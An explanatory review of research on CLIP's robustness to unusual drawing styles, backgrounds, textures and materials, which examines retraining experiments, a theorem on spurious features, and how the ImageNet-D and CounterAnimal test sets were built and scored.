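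In this account, language still contributes indirectly, because captions let a developer train on a very diverse set of images without paying anyone to label them.

### Removing close matches to the test images

These results do not rule out the possibility that CLIP is robust because it was trained on images similar to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

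That correlation does not settle the matter, since common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the close matches and retrained CLIP:

1. They reduced LAION-400M to 199.8 million images by deleting those that nearly repeated one another, and added ImageNet's training photographs with captions such as "a photo of a bench".
2. For each test image, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the cosine between vectors from an existing CLIP encoder.
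3. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than this photograph was.
4. They trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining images.

After the third step, the web data contain no images closer to the test set than those in ImageNet. The team did this for each of six test sets, then for all six together. The table shows accuracies in per cent for the most informative runs.

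| Filter applied to the training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.9 | 43.99 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 45.08 |
| Close matches to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.75 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 43.73 |
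| Close matches to any of the six | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |

With all six filters, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on ImageNet-Sketch, 5.0 on ImageNet-R, and just over one point on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet it rose by 0.4 points, which is probably noise, because filters aimed at other test sets changed that score by up to 1.3 points.

These losses are modest compared with CLIP's lead. ImageNet-trained networks that score 68.34% on ImageNet typically score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model trained without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.78%. It therefore kept a lead of about 30 points, even though its training data contained no image closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's own photographs were.

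In the same experiments, the team also deleted images in the opposite order, starting with those least like the test sets. A model trained on a selection of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M, matched the accuracy of one trained on twice as many. Much of the variety in the full collection evidently contributed nothing to these particular scores.

### Removing a whole style

The filter removed sketches that closely resembled a test sketch, but it left most other sketches in the training data. If a test image was a drawing of a dog, the training data could still include drawings of cats and many photographs of dogs. CLIP may have learned from the other drawings how drawings in general represent objects. Testing this requires removing all drawings from the training data.

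For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues divided images into three groups. "Natural" images keep the fine texture of the scene, while "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics, simplify or flatten it. The third group contained collages, images made up mainly of text, and other unclear cases. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand, then trained classifiers to sort the rest.

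The sorting showed that the earlier filter had missed many renditions. They made up at least 6.4% of the images left after all six filters, or about 12 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Several test sets, including ImageNet-R, also contained a mix of renditions and other images, so the team removed images of the wrong kind from the tests.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the sorted web data to build LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural did much worse on renditions than CLIP's usual results suggest. The researchers conclude that a significant part of CLIP's performance on such test sets comes from training on images in the same style, and that web-scale training gives an "illusion" of generalisation to unfamiliar styles.

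LAION-Natural is much smaller than the dataset it came from, and a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, so models should be compared at equal accuracy on ordinary photographs. The classifier used to select natural images also made mistakes. About 5% of the held-out LAION images it accepted as natural were something else. Any renditions left in LAION-Natural would have helped the model on the rendition tests, so this error makes the measured loss too small, if anything.

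The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a test drawing without having trained on a near-copy of it, but it does much better if its training set contains many drawings. The 2024 experiments also found some transfer between the two domains, so a model trained only on photographs can still recognise some drawings. An explanation of CLIP's robustness based on diverse training data should therefore specify what that diversity consists of. For sketches and paintings, a good part of it is having sketches and paintings in the training set.

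### The argument that the contrastive loss gives no protection

None of these experiments asks what CLIP learns when the background usually gives away the answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, who built the CounterAnimal photographs, analysed a simplified version of this problem. Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two typical backgrounds, a = 1 and a = −1. Each image has an object feature and a background feature:

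$$z_{obj} = y + \text{noise}, \qquad z_{bg} = \mu a + \text{noise}$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_obj and σ_bg. The background matches the class with probability p, and μ is the strength of the background signal relative to the object signal. The caption comes from the same two features as the image. Both encoders are linear, so each only multiplies its input by a matrix. They are trained with a linear version of CLIP's contrastive loss.

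The proof has four steps:

1. With enough training data, the two encoders combine into a matrix that records how strongly each image feature varies with each caption feature. Wang and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Xue and colleagues.
2. Because backgrounds usually match classes in training, the matrix links the background in an image with the object in a caption. The score for the correct class then becomes a weighted sum of the object feature and the background feature.
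3. When a test image has the wrong background, the background term changes sign and counts against the correct class.
4. The noise is Gaussian, so the probability that the background term outweighs the object term follows from the normal distribution.

For images whose background does not match their class, and apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows, the result is

$$\text{error} \geq 1 - \Phi(\kappa), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_{obj}^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{obj}^2)^2\sigma_{obj}^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_{bg}^2}}$$

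where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. The theorem assumes that p is close to 1, that the background feature is less noisy than the object feature, and that μ is at least (σ_obj² + 2)/2. The numerator is then about zero or negative, so the model is wrong on at least about half of the mismatched images. If σ_obj = 1, σ_bg = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 0.95, for example, the formula gives an error of at least 63% on mismatched images. The corresponding formula for matched images gives an accuracy of about 98%.

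The published algebra seems to contain a mistake. From the definitions, the link between background and object should have strength μ(2p − 1) instead of 2μp − 1, and the average background signal should be μ instead of 1. With these corrections, the error in the example is 77%, so the conclusion still holds.

The theorem does not establish that there is "no extra protection", because it covers only the contrastive model. It does not calculate the error of a label-trained classifier on the same data, so it can't show which of the two is more robust. Its assumptions also make the background a stronger and cleaner signal than the object, so almost any method that learns from such data would rely on the background. Real encoders are not linear, and real photographs have many object features, some of which may be easier to learn than the background. Rich captions may also contribute to robustness,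 and Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Xue and colleagues, the source of the proof's first step, as evidence that they do.

Wang and colleagues compared contrastive training with label-based training on ColoredCOCO, a dataset they built from images of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class had the background colour assigned to that class, and the rest had other colours. In the test set, each class appeared on colours assigned to other classes. The team fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the background colour. For the label-based version, they added a small classifier to the same image encoders and trained the whole network on labels.

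Neither kind of caption made the contrastive models noticeably more robust than the label-trained ones. An idealised text encoder that represented the captions perfectly gave a similar result. This agrees with what Fang and colleagues found for the contrastive loss on ImageNet. But all the models started from CLIP, so the experiment compares two ways of adapting CLIP to biased data and does not show what the contrastive loss does during the original training. The experiment also used plain coloured backgrounds, which are a much simpler cue than a real scene such as a swimming pool.

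Other experiments suggest that zero-shot CLIP does have some advantage on spurious features, but can lose it when trained further. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the images in each class by how strongly they showed its spurious features, then compared the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet labels on top of a fixed CLIP encoder sharply lowered effective robustness. *From What to How* (2025) also found zero-shot CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, though worse with ambiguous class names and with text that appears in the image. Both results fit OpenAI's earlier suggestion that CLIP benefits from never having trained on patterns specific to ImageNet. They do not conflict with the ColoredCOCO result, because the models in that experiment had all trained on the biased data.

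### Drawing style, surroundings and surfaces

In the retraining experiments, accuracy fell sharply on sketches, paintings and similar pictures after the filters removed such pictures from the training data. Texture is involved only because drawings simplify it. A photograph of a knitted backpack keeps its fine texture, so it would normally count as natural and stay in LAION-Natural. The poor results on renditions therefore do not imply that CLIP would fail on such a photograph.

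The retraining result on ObjectNet is the most relevant to background, although ObjectNet varies more than background. The filter removed only 266,025 web images that were more similar to ObjectNet than ImageNet's own photographs were, which lowered accuracy by 0.26 points. Near-copies in the web data are therefore unlikely to explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet. But the filter kept almost every picture of a household object in an odd place, so CLIP may still have learned from thousands of them.

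Training on a very large dataset also does not appear to remove sensitivity to background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of bird images pasted onto scenes of land or water. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million, was less sensitive to the change of background. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not show that less data helps.

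Material has been studied less than background or texture. ImageNet-R includes sculptures, but the experiments report a single score for sculptures, paintings, cartoons and toys together. Researchers could test whether CLIP can recognise a glass bench without having seen one by deleting every picture of glass furniture from the training data, keeping other benches and glass objects, and retraining. They could test backgrounds the same way by deleting pictures of benches near water.

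## Tests on hard images made by diffusion models

Generating pictures of glass benches and testing a trained model on them takes much less compute than retraining CLIP without pictures of glass furniture. Such a test can't establish whether the model saw similar pictures in training, but it can cover thousands of combinations that no photographer would stage.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, each guided by a text prompt. Zhang and colleagues used one to make ImageNet-D, the test set that includes the bench in the swimming pool. Rusak and colleagues (2022) had already used the name *ImageNet-D* for an unrelated collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and drawings.

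### The construction of ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They took the 113 object classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. From Broden, an existing dataset of labelled visual concepts, they took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.
2. They paired every class with every background, texture and material, which gives 61,811 combinations, and had Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw them. The class named in the prompt became the correct label.
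3. They ran four surrogate models on the pictures and kept only those that all four misclassified. Three of the surrogates were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, its 336-pixel version and CLIP's ResNet50). The other was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.
4. Graduate students checked the remaining pictures, and crowd workers then assessed the quality of the labels.

This left 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. In one image, a plunger lies on a badminton court, and CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled it "tennis racket". The same model mistook a freckled spatula for a measuring cup and a painted ladle for a mixing bowl.

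The third step relies on images that several models get wrong, which Zhang and colleagues call shared failures. They call these failures transferable if a model that had no part in choosing the images also does badly on them. To test this, they built image sets using one to eight surrogate models and measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on each set. Accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, though more slowly beyond four.

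The human check was careful in some respects. Ten workers judged each image they were shown, in batches of up to 20. Every batch included an easy picture of the object, a picture of something else and two repeated pictures, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The remaining 679 workers completed 1,540 batches, with 91.09% agreement.

But the workers had an easier task than the models. They were given the object's name and asked whether they could recognise it in the picture, and whether the thing shown could serve as that object. Someone who would not have thought of "plunger" unprompted could still answer yes when asked about one. The check therefore supports the labels, but it doesn't measure how often people would have given them unprompted. It also didn't test whether the models' answers were defensible, as "tennis racket" would be if the generator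 had drawn a racket-like object on the court.

### Scores by background, texture and material

The scores below are percentages from the paper and its appendix. The multimodal language models answered an easier question than the classifiers, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not comparable.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
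| ResNet101 | 67.66 | 12.38 | 13.65 | 13.44 | 12.64 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 7.68 | 14.06 | 15.53 | 9.27 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna 13B | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Hermes-Yi-34B | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 |

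Background images make up 78% of ImageNet-D, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on them and hides a difference between the multimodal models. MiniGPT-4 scores about the same on background, texture and material images, while every LLaVA version does worse on texture and material than on background.

Zhang and colleagues remark that LLaVA-NeXT scores below LLaVA-1.5, although it beats the older model on other benchmarks. This is true of the version with the larger language model, Hermes-Yi-34B, which is the only one in the main text. The appendix also lists LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5's language model, and this version scores slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5. The choice of language model evidently affects scores on these images, even though the difficulty is supposed to be visual.

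Among the classifiers, CLIP ViT-B/16 scores well above ImageNet-trained networks of similar ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-D. A straight line fitted to the 17 ImageNet-trained networks in the appendix predicts about 11% for a network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP scores 21.9%. However, ImageNet accuracy predicts scores on ImageNet-D much less well than scores on ObjectNet, with an r² of only about 0.4 compared with the 0.95 that Taori and colleagues found for ObjectNet. CLIP's effective robustness, its margin above the line, is therefore less informative on ImageNet-D.

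Among the CLIP models, ViT-B/32 scores 33.33% on the texture images, about ten points more than ViT-B/16, even though ViT-B/16 is more accurate on ImageNet. With 498 images, a gap of that size is unlikely to be noise. One possible reason is that ViT-B/16, which reads images in smaller patches, makes mistakes more like those of the ViT-L/14 surrogates. If so, the score partly measures how much a model differs from the surrogates.

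### How much of the drop comes from selection

Before images were selected for ImageNet-D, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the generated background pictures, 94.02% of the texture pictures and 93.75% of the material pictures. It scored 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. Generated pictures of objects in unlikely places were therefore easier for it than ordinary photographs, presumably because the generator tends to draw one large, clear object. ImageNet-D includes only images that this model misclassified, so at most 4.2% of the generated background pictures and at most about 6% of the others could have entered the set.

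ImageNet-D contains about 16 material images for every 100 class-material combinations, while textures and backgrounds have 9 and 7 images for every 100 of their own combinations. If the generator drew equally many pictures for each combination, a material prompt was about twice as likely as a background prompt to yield an image that passed all the filters. This doesn't show that material is the harder change for CLIP, because the generator may draw less recognisable objects when the material is unlikely.

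A small calculation shows how selection can turn a score of 94% into one of 20%. Suppose that a share h of the pictures is hard, for any reason at all, and that every model has a probability a of misclassifying a hard picture and b of misclassifying an easy one. Suppose also that, within each group, the models err independently. If k surrogates choose the images, the accuracy of a new model on the selected set is

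$$A_k = 1 - \frac{h\,a^{k+1} + (1-h)\,b^{k+1}}{h\,a^{k} + (1-h)\,b^{k}}$$

The denominator is the probability that all k surrogates misclassify a picture, and the numerator is the probability that the new model does so too. With the invented values h = 5%, a = 80% and b = 2%, the results are:

| Surrogates | Accuracy of a new model on the selected images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 21% |
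| 4 | 20% |

The new model is as accurate as the surrogates and is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls because selection discards nearly all the easy pictures, and levels off once few of them remain, much as Zhang and colleagues observed beyond four surrogates. If models had no hard pictures in common, selection would leave a new model's accuracy at 94%. The low scores on ImageNet-D are therefore evidence that different models fail on the same generated pictures, but we can't tell from them how common such pictures are or what makes them hard.

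As a control, Zhang and colleagues also applied the same surrogates to ImageNet and kept the photographs that every surrogate misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, shared failures only | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

They see this as support for using synthetic data, since generated images expose the failures of new models about as well as photographs do. But the result complicates the study of robustness, because selection alone, with no change of background, texture or material, lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, more than the 46-point drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-D. All three models were less accurate on the selected photographs than on the selected generated images.

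The control probably overstates the effect of selection somewhat. Some ImageNet photographs have wrong labels or show several objects, and all four models are likely to "misclassify" these. People had checked ImageNet-D for such problems, but the paper doesn't mention a similar check of the selected photographs. Even with a generous allowance for bad labels, though, there is no basis for attributing the 46 points to unusual backgrounds and materials.

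A cleaner comparison would use the same generator to make images from plain prompts, such as "a photo of a backpack", and from prompts that add a wheat field, then compare accuracy on the two sets without filtering either. The paper reports no accuracy for images from plain prompts, and unfiltered results for only one model.

Selecting test images by model errors may still work. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes a stricter version, which uses classifiers' errors to select a pairing of object and background instead of individual pictures. It uses 40 ImageNet classifiers, each from a different architecture family, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. The researchers sorted them by accuracy into 20 pairs of neighbours and flipped a coin to assign one of each pair to a selection half and the other to an evaluation half. They used only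 the selection half to choose the pairing of object and background.

This design addresses two weaknesses of ImageNet-D. First, a single picture can be hard because the generator rendered it badly. A pairing that stays hard in new pictures is more likely to be hard because of the background. Second, the two halves share no architecture family, while Zhang and colleagues' "unseen" models included close relatives of the surrogates. CLIP ViT-B/16 was trained on the same data as the three CLIP surrogates, and LLaVA contains one of them.

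The test images in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* are made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, and the pasting itself might confuse a classifier. To guard against this, the researchers compared 800 original images with 800 that differed only by the paste. They excluded a classifier from an image set if its number of correct answers differed by more than eight between the originals and the pasted versions.

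### A choice between two names

Multimodal language models answer in free text, which is hard to mark. A model that answers "a wooden seat" may or may not have recognised the bench. Zhang and colleagues instead had the models choose between two names, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated most probable.

MiniGPT-4's drop of 17 points is not directly comparable with CLIP ViT-B/16's drop of 46, because random guessing would score 50% on MiniGPT-4's questions but only about 1% for a classifier choosing among 113 classes. If the ImageNet questions had the same format, MiniGPT-4 fell from 39 points above chance to 22, losing over two-fifths of its lead over guessing. LLaVA scored 49.65%, which is no better than guessing, so it lost its entire lead.

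CLIP ViT-L/14 would score the same choosing between the correct class and its highest-scoring wrong class as it would choosing among all 113 classes, because its answer is always one of those two. On ImageNet-D that score is zero, since the set contains only images that it misclassified. The shorter list makes the test easier for other models, because the only mistake they can still make is to choose CLIP ViT-L/14's wrong answer.

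LLaVA's scores of 40.53% on texture and 36.28% on material are below chance. With about 500 images in each group, random guessing would nearly always score between 45% and 55%, so something biased LLaVA towards the wrong name. The most likely cause is its image encoder, which is the same CLIP ViT-L/14 that supplied the wrong names. If the encoder's vectors for a painted ladle resemble those for a mixing bowl, a language model that receives them may well make the same mistake.

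The order of the two names could also affect the results. The published question template puts the correct class first, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling. If the order was fixed, a model that always chose the first name would score 100% without looking at the picture. In general, if a model picks the first name regardless of the picture on a share g of the questions, and has accuracy q on the others, its score is

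$$\text{score} = g + (1 - g)\,q$$

A moderate preference for the first name (g = 44%) combined with pure guessing (q = 50%) would produce LLaVA-1.5's score of 71.95%. There is no evidence that LLaVA-1.5 had such a preference, but the scores alone can't rule it out. A preference for the second name could similarly have lowered LLaVA's score below 50%, but it would have to be weak, since LLaVA scored 79.32% on ImageNet. A fixed preference for either position also can't easily explain why LLaVA scored 17 points lower on material than on background.

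The usual safeguard is to ask every question twice, once with the names in each order, and to count only the pictures the model gets right both times. Another option is to give the model all 113 names, or to let it answer freely and match its answer to the nearest class name. Either would bring the label space closer to that of the classifiers.

### What the image encoder keeps

LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, another of the surrogates. This encoder failed on every picture in ImageNet-D when used as a zero-shot classifier, yet LLaVA-1.5 chose the right name for 72% of them. This suggests, but does not establish, that the patch vectors had recorded the object and only the summary vector had lost it.

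The comparison is weaker than it looks because the wrong names came from the ordinary ViT-L/14, not the 336-pixel version. If the ordinary version mistook a bench for swimming trunks and the 336-pixel version mistook it for a bathtub, both would have failed, but the 336-pixel version might still choose correctly between "bench" and "swimming trunks". Its score on the two-name questions could therefore be above zero. The original LLaVA, whose encoder would score zero, scored 49.65%, no better than guessing. The unknown effect of the order of names weakens the comparison further.

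Better evidence comes from an experiment with CLIP alone. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on the background images of ImageNet-D after removing the backgrounds. The procedure was:

1. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into its separate objects, produced a mask for each object.
2. For each mask, the program painted everything outside it grey, cropped the picture to a square around the object and enlarged the result.
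3. Five CLIP models classified every cut-out, and the program kept the one about which they were on average most certain.
4. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified that cut-out, choosing among the class names of the dataset.

As a diagnostic, Rubinstein and colleagues also replaced the third step with one that used the correct label to keep the cut-out for which CLIP gave the true class the highest probability. This is no use in practice, but it separates the problem of recognising the object from that of finding it.

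| What CLIP ViT-L/14 received | Accuracy on background images |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 17.6% |
| The cut-out about which five CLIP models were most certain | 60.4% |
| The cut-out that best fitted the true class | 68.0% |

When the background was removed, CLIP recognised most of the objects it had missed. Most of them must therefore have been drawn well enough for CLIP to identify, though this may not be true of every image, including the bench in the pool. The image encoder can identify these objects from their own pixels, but when the background is also in view, as with the pool around the bench, its summary vector no longer clearly identifies the object.

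Some of the gain may come from cropping and enlarging the object, which makes it easier to see whatever the background. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP that receives the mask as an extra channel and still sees the whole picture. Its accuracy rose from 23.5% to 44.7% when the mask was chosen automatically, and to 53.9% when the label was used to choose it. This suggests that directing the model to the object helps even without enlargement, though less than cutting the object out.

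Selection also inflates such gains. ImageNet-D contains only misclassified pictures, and if a model misclassifies a picture narrowly, almost any change to the picture may correct the error. The first row of the table suggests this, because CLIP ViT-L/14 should score zero, yet Rubinstein and colleagues measured 17.6% without altering the images. Small differences in the class names, the prompt or the resizing of the pictures could account for that, which would mean that more than a sixth of the failures depended on such details. Similarly, the ordinary ResNet50 that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline in a comparison of data-augmentation methods scored 10.22% on ImageNet-D, although one of the surrogates was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The two may have had different weights.

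Neither caveat seems large enough to explain a rise of more than 40 points. A useful control would be to crop and enlarge the object but keep its background. If accuracy stayed near 20%, the background would account for nearly all of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also used ImageNet-D pictures as search queries and had CLIP retrieve the most similar photographs from ImageNet. The retrieved photographs they show either share the query's background or contain an object that goes with that background, instead of showing the same class of object as the query. They chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

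### The generator's influence

Stable Diffusion 2.1 processes prompts with a CLIP-type text encoder from the OpenCLIP project. This could favour CLIP, though the ImageNet-D paper doesn't discuss it. The generator draws whatever fits the text vector for "bench", so its benches may show the features that CLIP-type models associate with the word. This could explain why CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 94 to 96% on the unfiltered pictures, but a simpler possible explanation is that the pictures are clean and uncluttered.

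Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet-trained network on the unfiltered pictures would help decide between these explanations. If both gained about 20 points over their ImageNet scores, the pictures would just be easy. If only CLIP gained, the shared type of text encoder would be the likely cause. The selection of the final set works against any such advantage for CLIP, because it removed every picture that at least one of the three CLIP surrogates recognised. How far the two effects cancel is unknown, so CLIP's lead of about 11 points over ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-D is weak evidence of greater robustness.

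The generator may also have trouble separating objects from backgrounds. To use a diffusion model as a classifier, a program adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it under the prompt for each class, and picks the class whose prompt gives the smallest reconstruction error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared a diffusion classifier with an OpenCLIP model on pictures with altered backgrounds. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.43% on the original pictures to 76.76% and 72.38% when the backgrounds had misleading colours and textures, while the OpenCLIP model's fell far less. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier reached 81.30% and the OpenCLIP model 97.14%.

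This is partly because the reconstruction error is summed over all pixels, so a large background outweighs a small object. The result makes it reasonable to check whether Stable Diffusion draws worse benches in pools than in parks, but doesn't prove that it does, because drawing a picture is a different task from classifying one. If an object takes on features of its background, such as a bench with the sheen and colour of a pool float, the picture is likely to fool all four surrogates and so survive the selection. The filter therefore keeps the generator's drawing mistakes as well as images the models get wrong, and only the human check removes the drawing mistakes.

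### Newer encoders and other generated tests

AIMv2, a newer encoder from Apple, does better than CLIP on ImageNet-D. Sahota tested both models on all 4,835 images, with the dataset's class names as the options, in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, a tutorial on the website of the software company Voxel51. AIMv2 scored 41.92%. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07%, about 3.5 points more than in the original ImageNet-D paper. Apple trained AIMv2 to predict the next patch of an image and then the words of its caption, instead of matching images with captions as CLIP does.

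The training method may not be the reason for the difference. The AIMv2 model is larger than CLIP ViT-B/32 and uses 14-pixel patches instead of 32-pixel ones. The image selection also favours AIMv2, because CLIP ViT-B/32 was trained on the same 400 million pairs as three of the surrogates used to choose the images and probably shares many of their mistakes, while none of the surrogates is related to AIMv2. A model from a new family can therefore score higher than CLIP on ImageNet-D without being more accurate on the unfiltered pictures.

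The same reservation applies to SigLIP, which reached 78.5% on the background images when Rubinstein and colleagues tested it with cut-outs. They compare this with the 73.3% that Zhang and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5. SigLIP's result is more impressive in that it had to choose among all the class names, while LLaVA-1.5 chose between two. But SigLIP's cut-outs apparently came from the procedure that uses the correct label, as CLIP's did in the same comparison. Both re-evaluations tested image encoders, and the multimodal scores that Rubinstein and colleagues list come from the original paper.

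More recent generated benchmarks test whole scenes instead of single objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) introduces ContraSense, a set of questions about pictures that contradict common sense. A language model wrote the captions and multiple-choice questions, and an image generator drew a picture for each caption. Five experts then removed pictures that had failed or didn't match their captions, and corrected the text. The final benchmark has 4,698 questions, from an initial 18,000 image-caption pairs.

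This way of filtering has a clear advantage over ImageNet-D's. The experts judged whether a picture matched its caption, not whether a model got it wrong, so a model's score on ContraSense is closer to its ordinary accuracy on pictures of this kind. The score still depends on which scenes the language model produced and which of them the generator could draw. The generator probably fails most often on the strangest scenes, so those are the most likely to be missing from the test.

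According to *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, the automatically written questions often had more than one correct answer, left unclear which object they referred to, or gave away their own answers, so that a model could answer without the picture. ImageNet-D uses class names instead of questions and avoids the last problem, because neither "bench" nor "swimming trunks" hints at which is correct, provided that the correct name doesn't always come first.

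## Tests on photographs sorted by background

Wang and colleagues collected 13,100 photographs of real animals for CounterAnimal, a test set that compares a model's accuracy on the same kind of animal in front of two different backgrounds. Using photographs avoids the drawing mistakes of an image generator.

### The construction of CounterAnimal

The team worked in four steps:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet's class list and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
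2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous photographs by hand, along with those in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the picture.
3. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as "snow", "grass", "water" or "sky", and left out those that were hard to label.
4. They had a surrogate model, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, classify the photographs. They kept the classes in which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group for that class, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

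This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The surrogate was used to select backgrounds rather than individual photographs, so a photograph of a flamingo against the sky stays in the hard group even if the surrogate recognised the bird. The selection is therefore much milder than in ImageNet-D, which contains only pictures that every surrogate misclassified.

Some of the gap can still arise by chance. Suppose a class has four backgrounds with 130 photographs each, and the surrogate's true accuracy is 50% on all of them. Its measured accuracy on each would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and the best and worst of the four would differ by about 9 points on average. Such a class would often pass a five-point threshold. The surrogate's actual drop was at least 10 points in every class and 30.18 on average, so chance cannot explain most of it, but it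 probably adds a few points. Part of this chance gap may also appear in other models, because a batch of photographs that happens to be blurry or awkwardly posed is harder for them too.

*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, the same team's project page, calls the two groups "common" and "counter". Those names imply that the hard backgrounds are rarer. Wang and colleagues did not check this during selection, but they later looked up the animals in LAION-5B, a larger web collection, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 best matches for each. In 36 of the 44 classes they list, the easy background was more frequent.

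### Polar bears, water snakes and arctic foxes

The surrogate correctly labelled 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. These percentages fit 126 and 110 photographs, which would mean 3 errors on snow and 32 on grass. A difference of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is also consistent with the web data, where the search found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. A larger encoder trained on the same data, ViT-L/14, correctly labelled 100% on snow and 90.91% on grass.

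The surrogate's largest drop was on water snakes, from 68.87% in water to 1.23% on the ground. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 had nearly as large a drop, from 72.85% to 8.59%. Rarity alone does not explain the failure, because the search found water snakes on the ground almost as often as in water, 29 times compared with 34. The drop depends on how strongly a background favours one class over others. ImageNet has many other snake classes, and a snake on bare ground could belong to most of them. The class name may also contribute, because a text vector for "water snake" presumably lies closer to pictures that contain water. An ImageNet-trained network doesn't use the class name, so it can't make that mistake.

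For arctic foxes, accuracy fell from 67.48% on snow to 26.05% on grass, although the search found slightly more of them on grass (26) than on snow (23). Most arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer, so the animals in the two groups look different. Ptarmigans, for which snow is also the easy background and grass the hard one, change colour with the season too. For such classes, the accuracy drop measures the change in the animal's appearance together with the change of background.

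### Model size and training data

Every CLIP model with useful accuracy did worse on the hard photographs. The table gives the drop in percentage points for three encoders and five sets of training data. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web collections filtered strictly for quality. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M. Each accuracy is an average over the 45 classes, so every class counts equally, however many photographs it has.

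| Encoder | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.18 | 24.20 | 23.51 | 22.22 | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.94 | 20.00 | 16.52 | 16.12 | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.59 | 15.96 | 15.10 | 9.39 | 10.22 |

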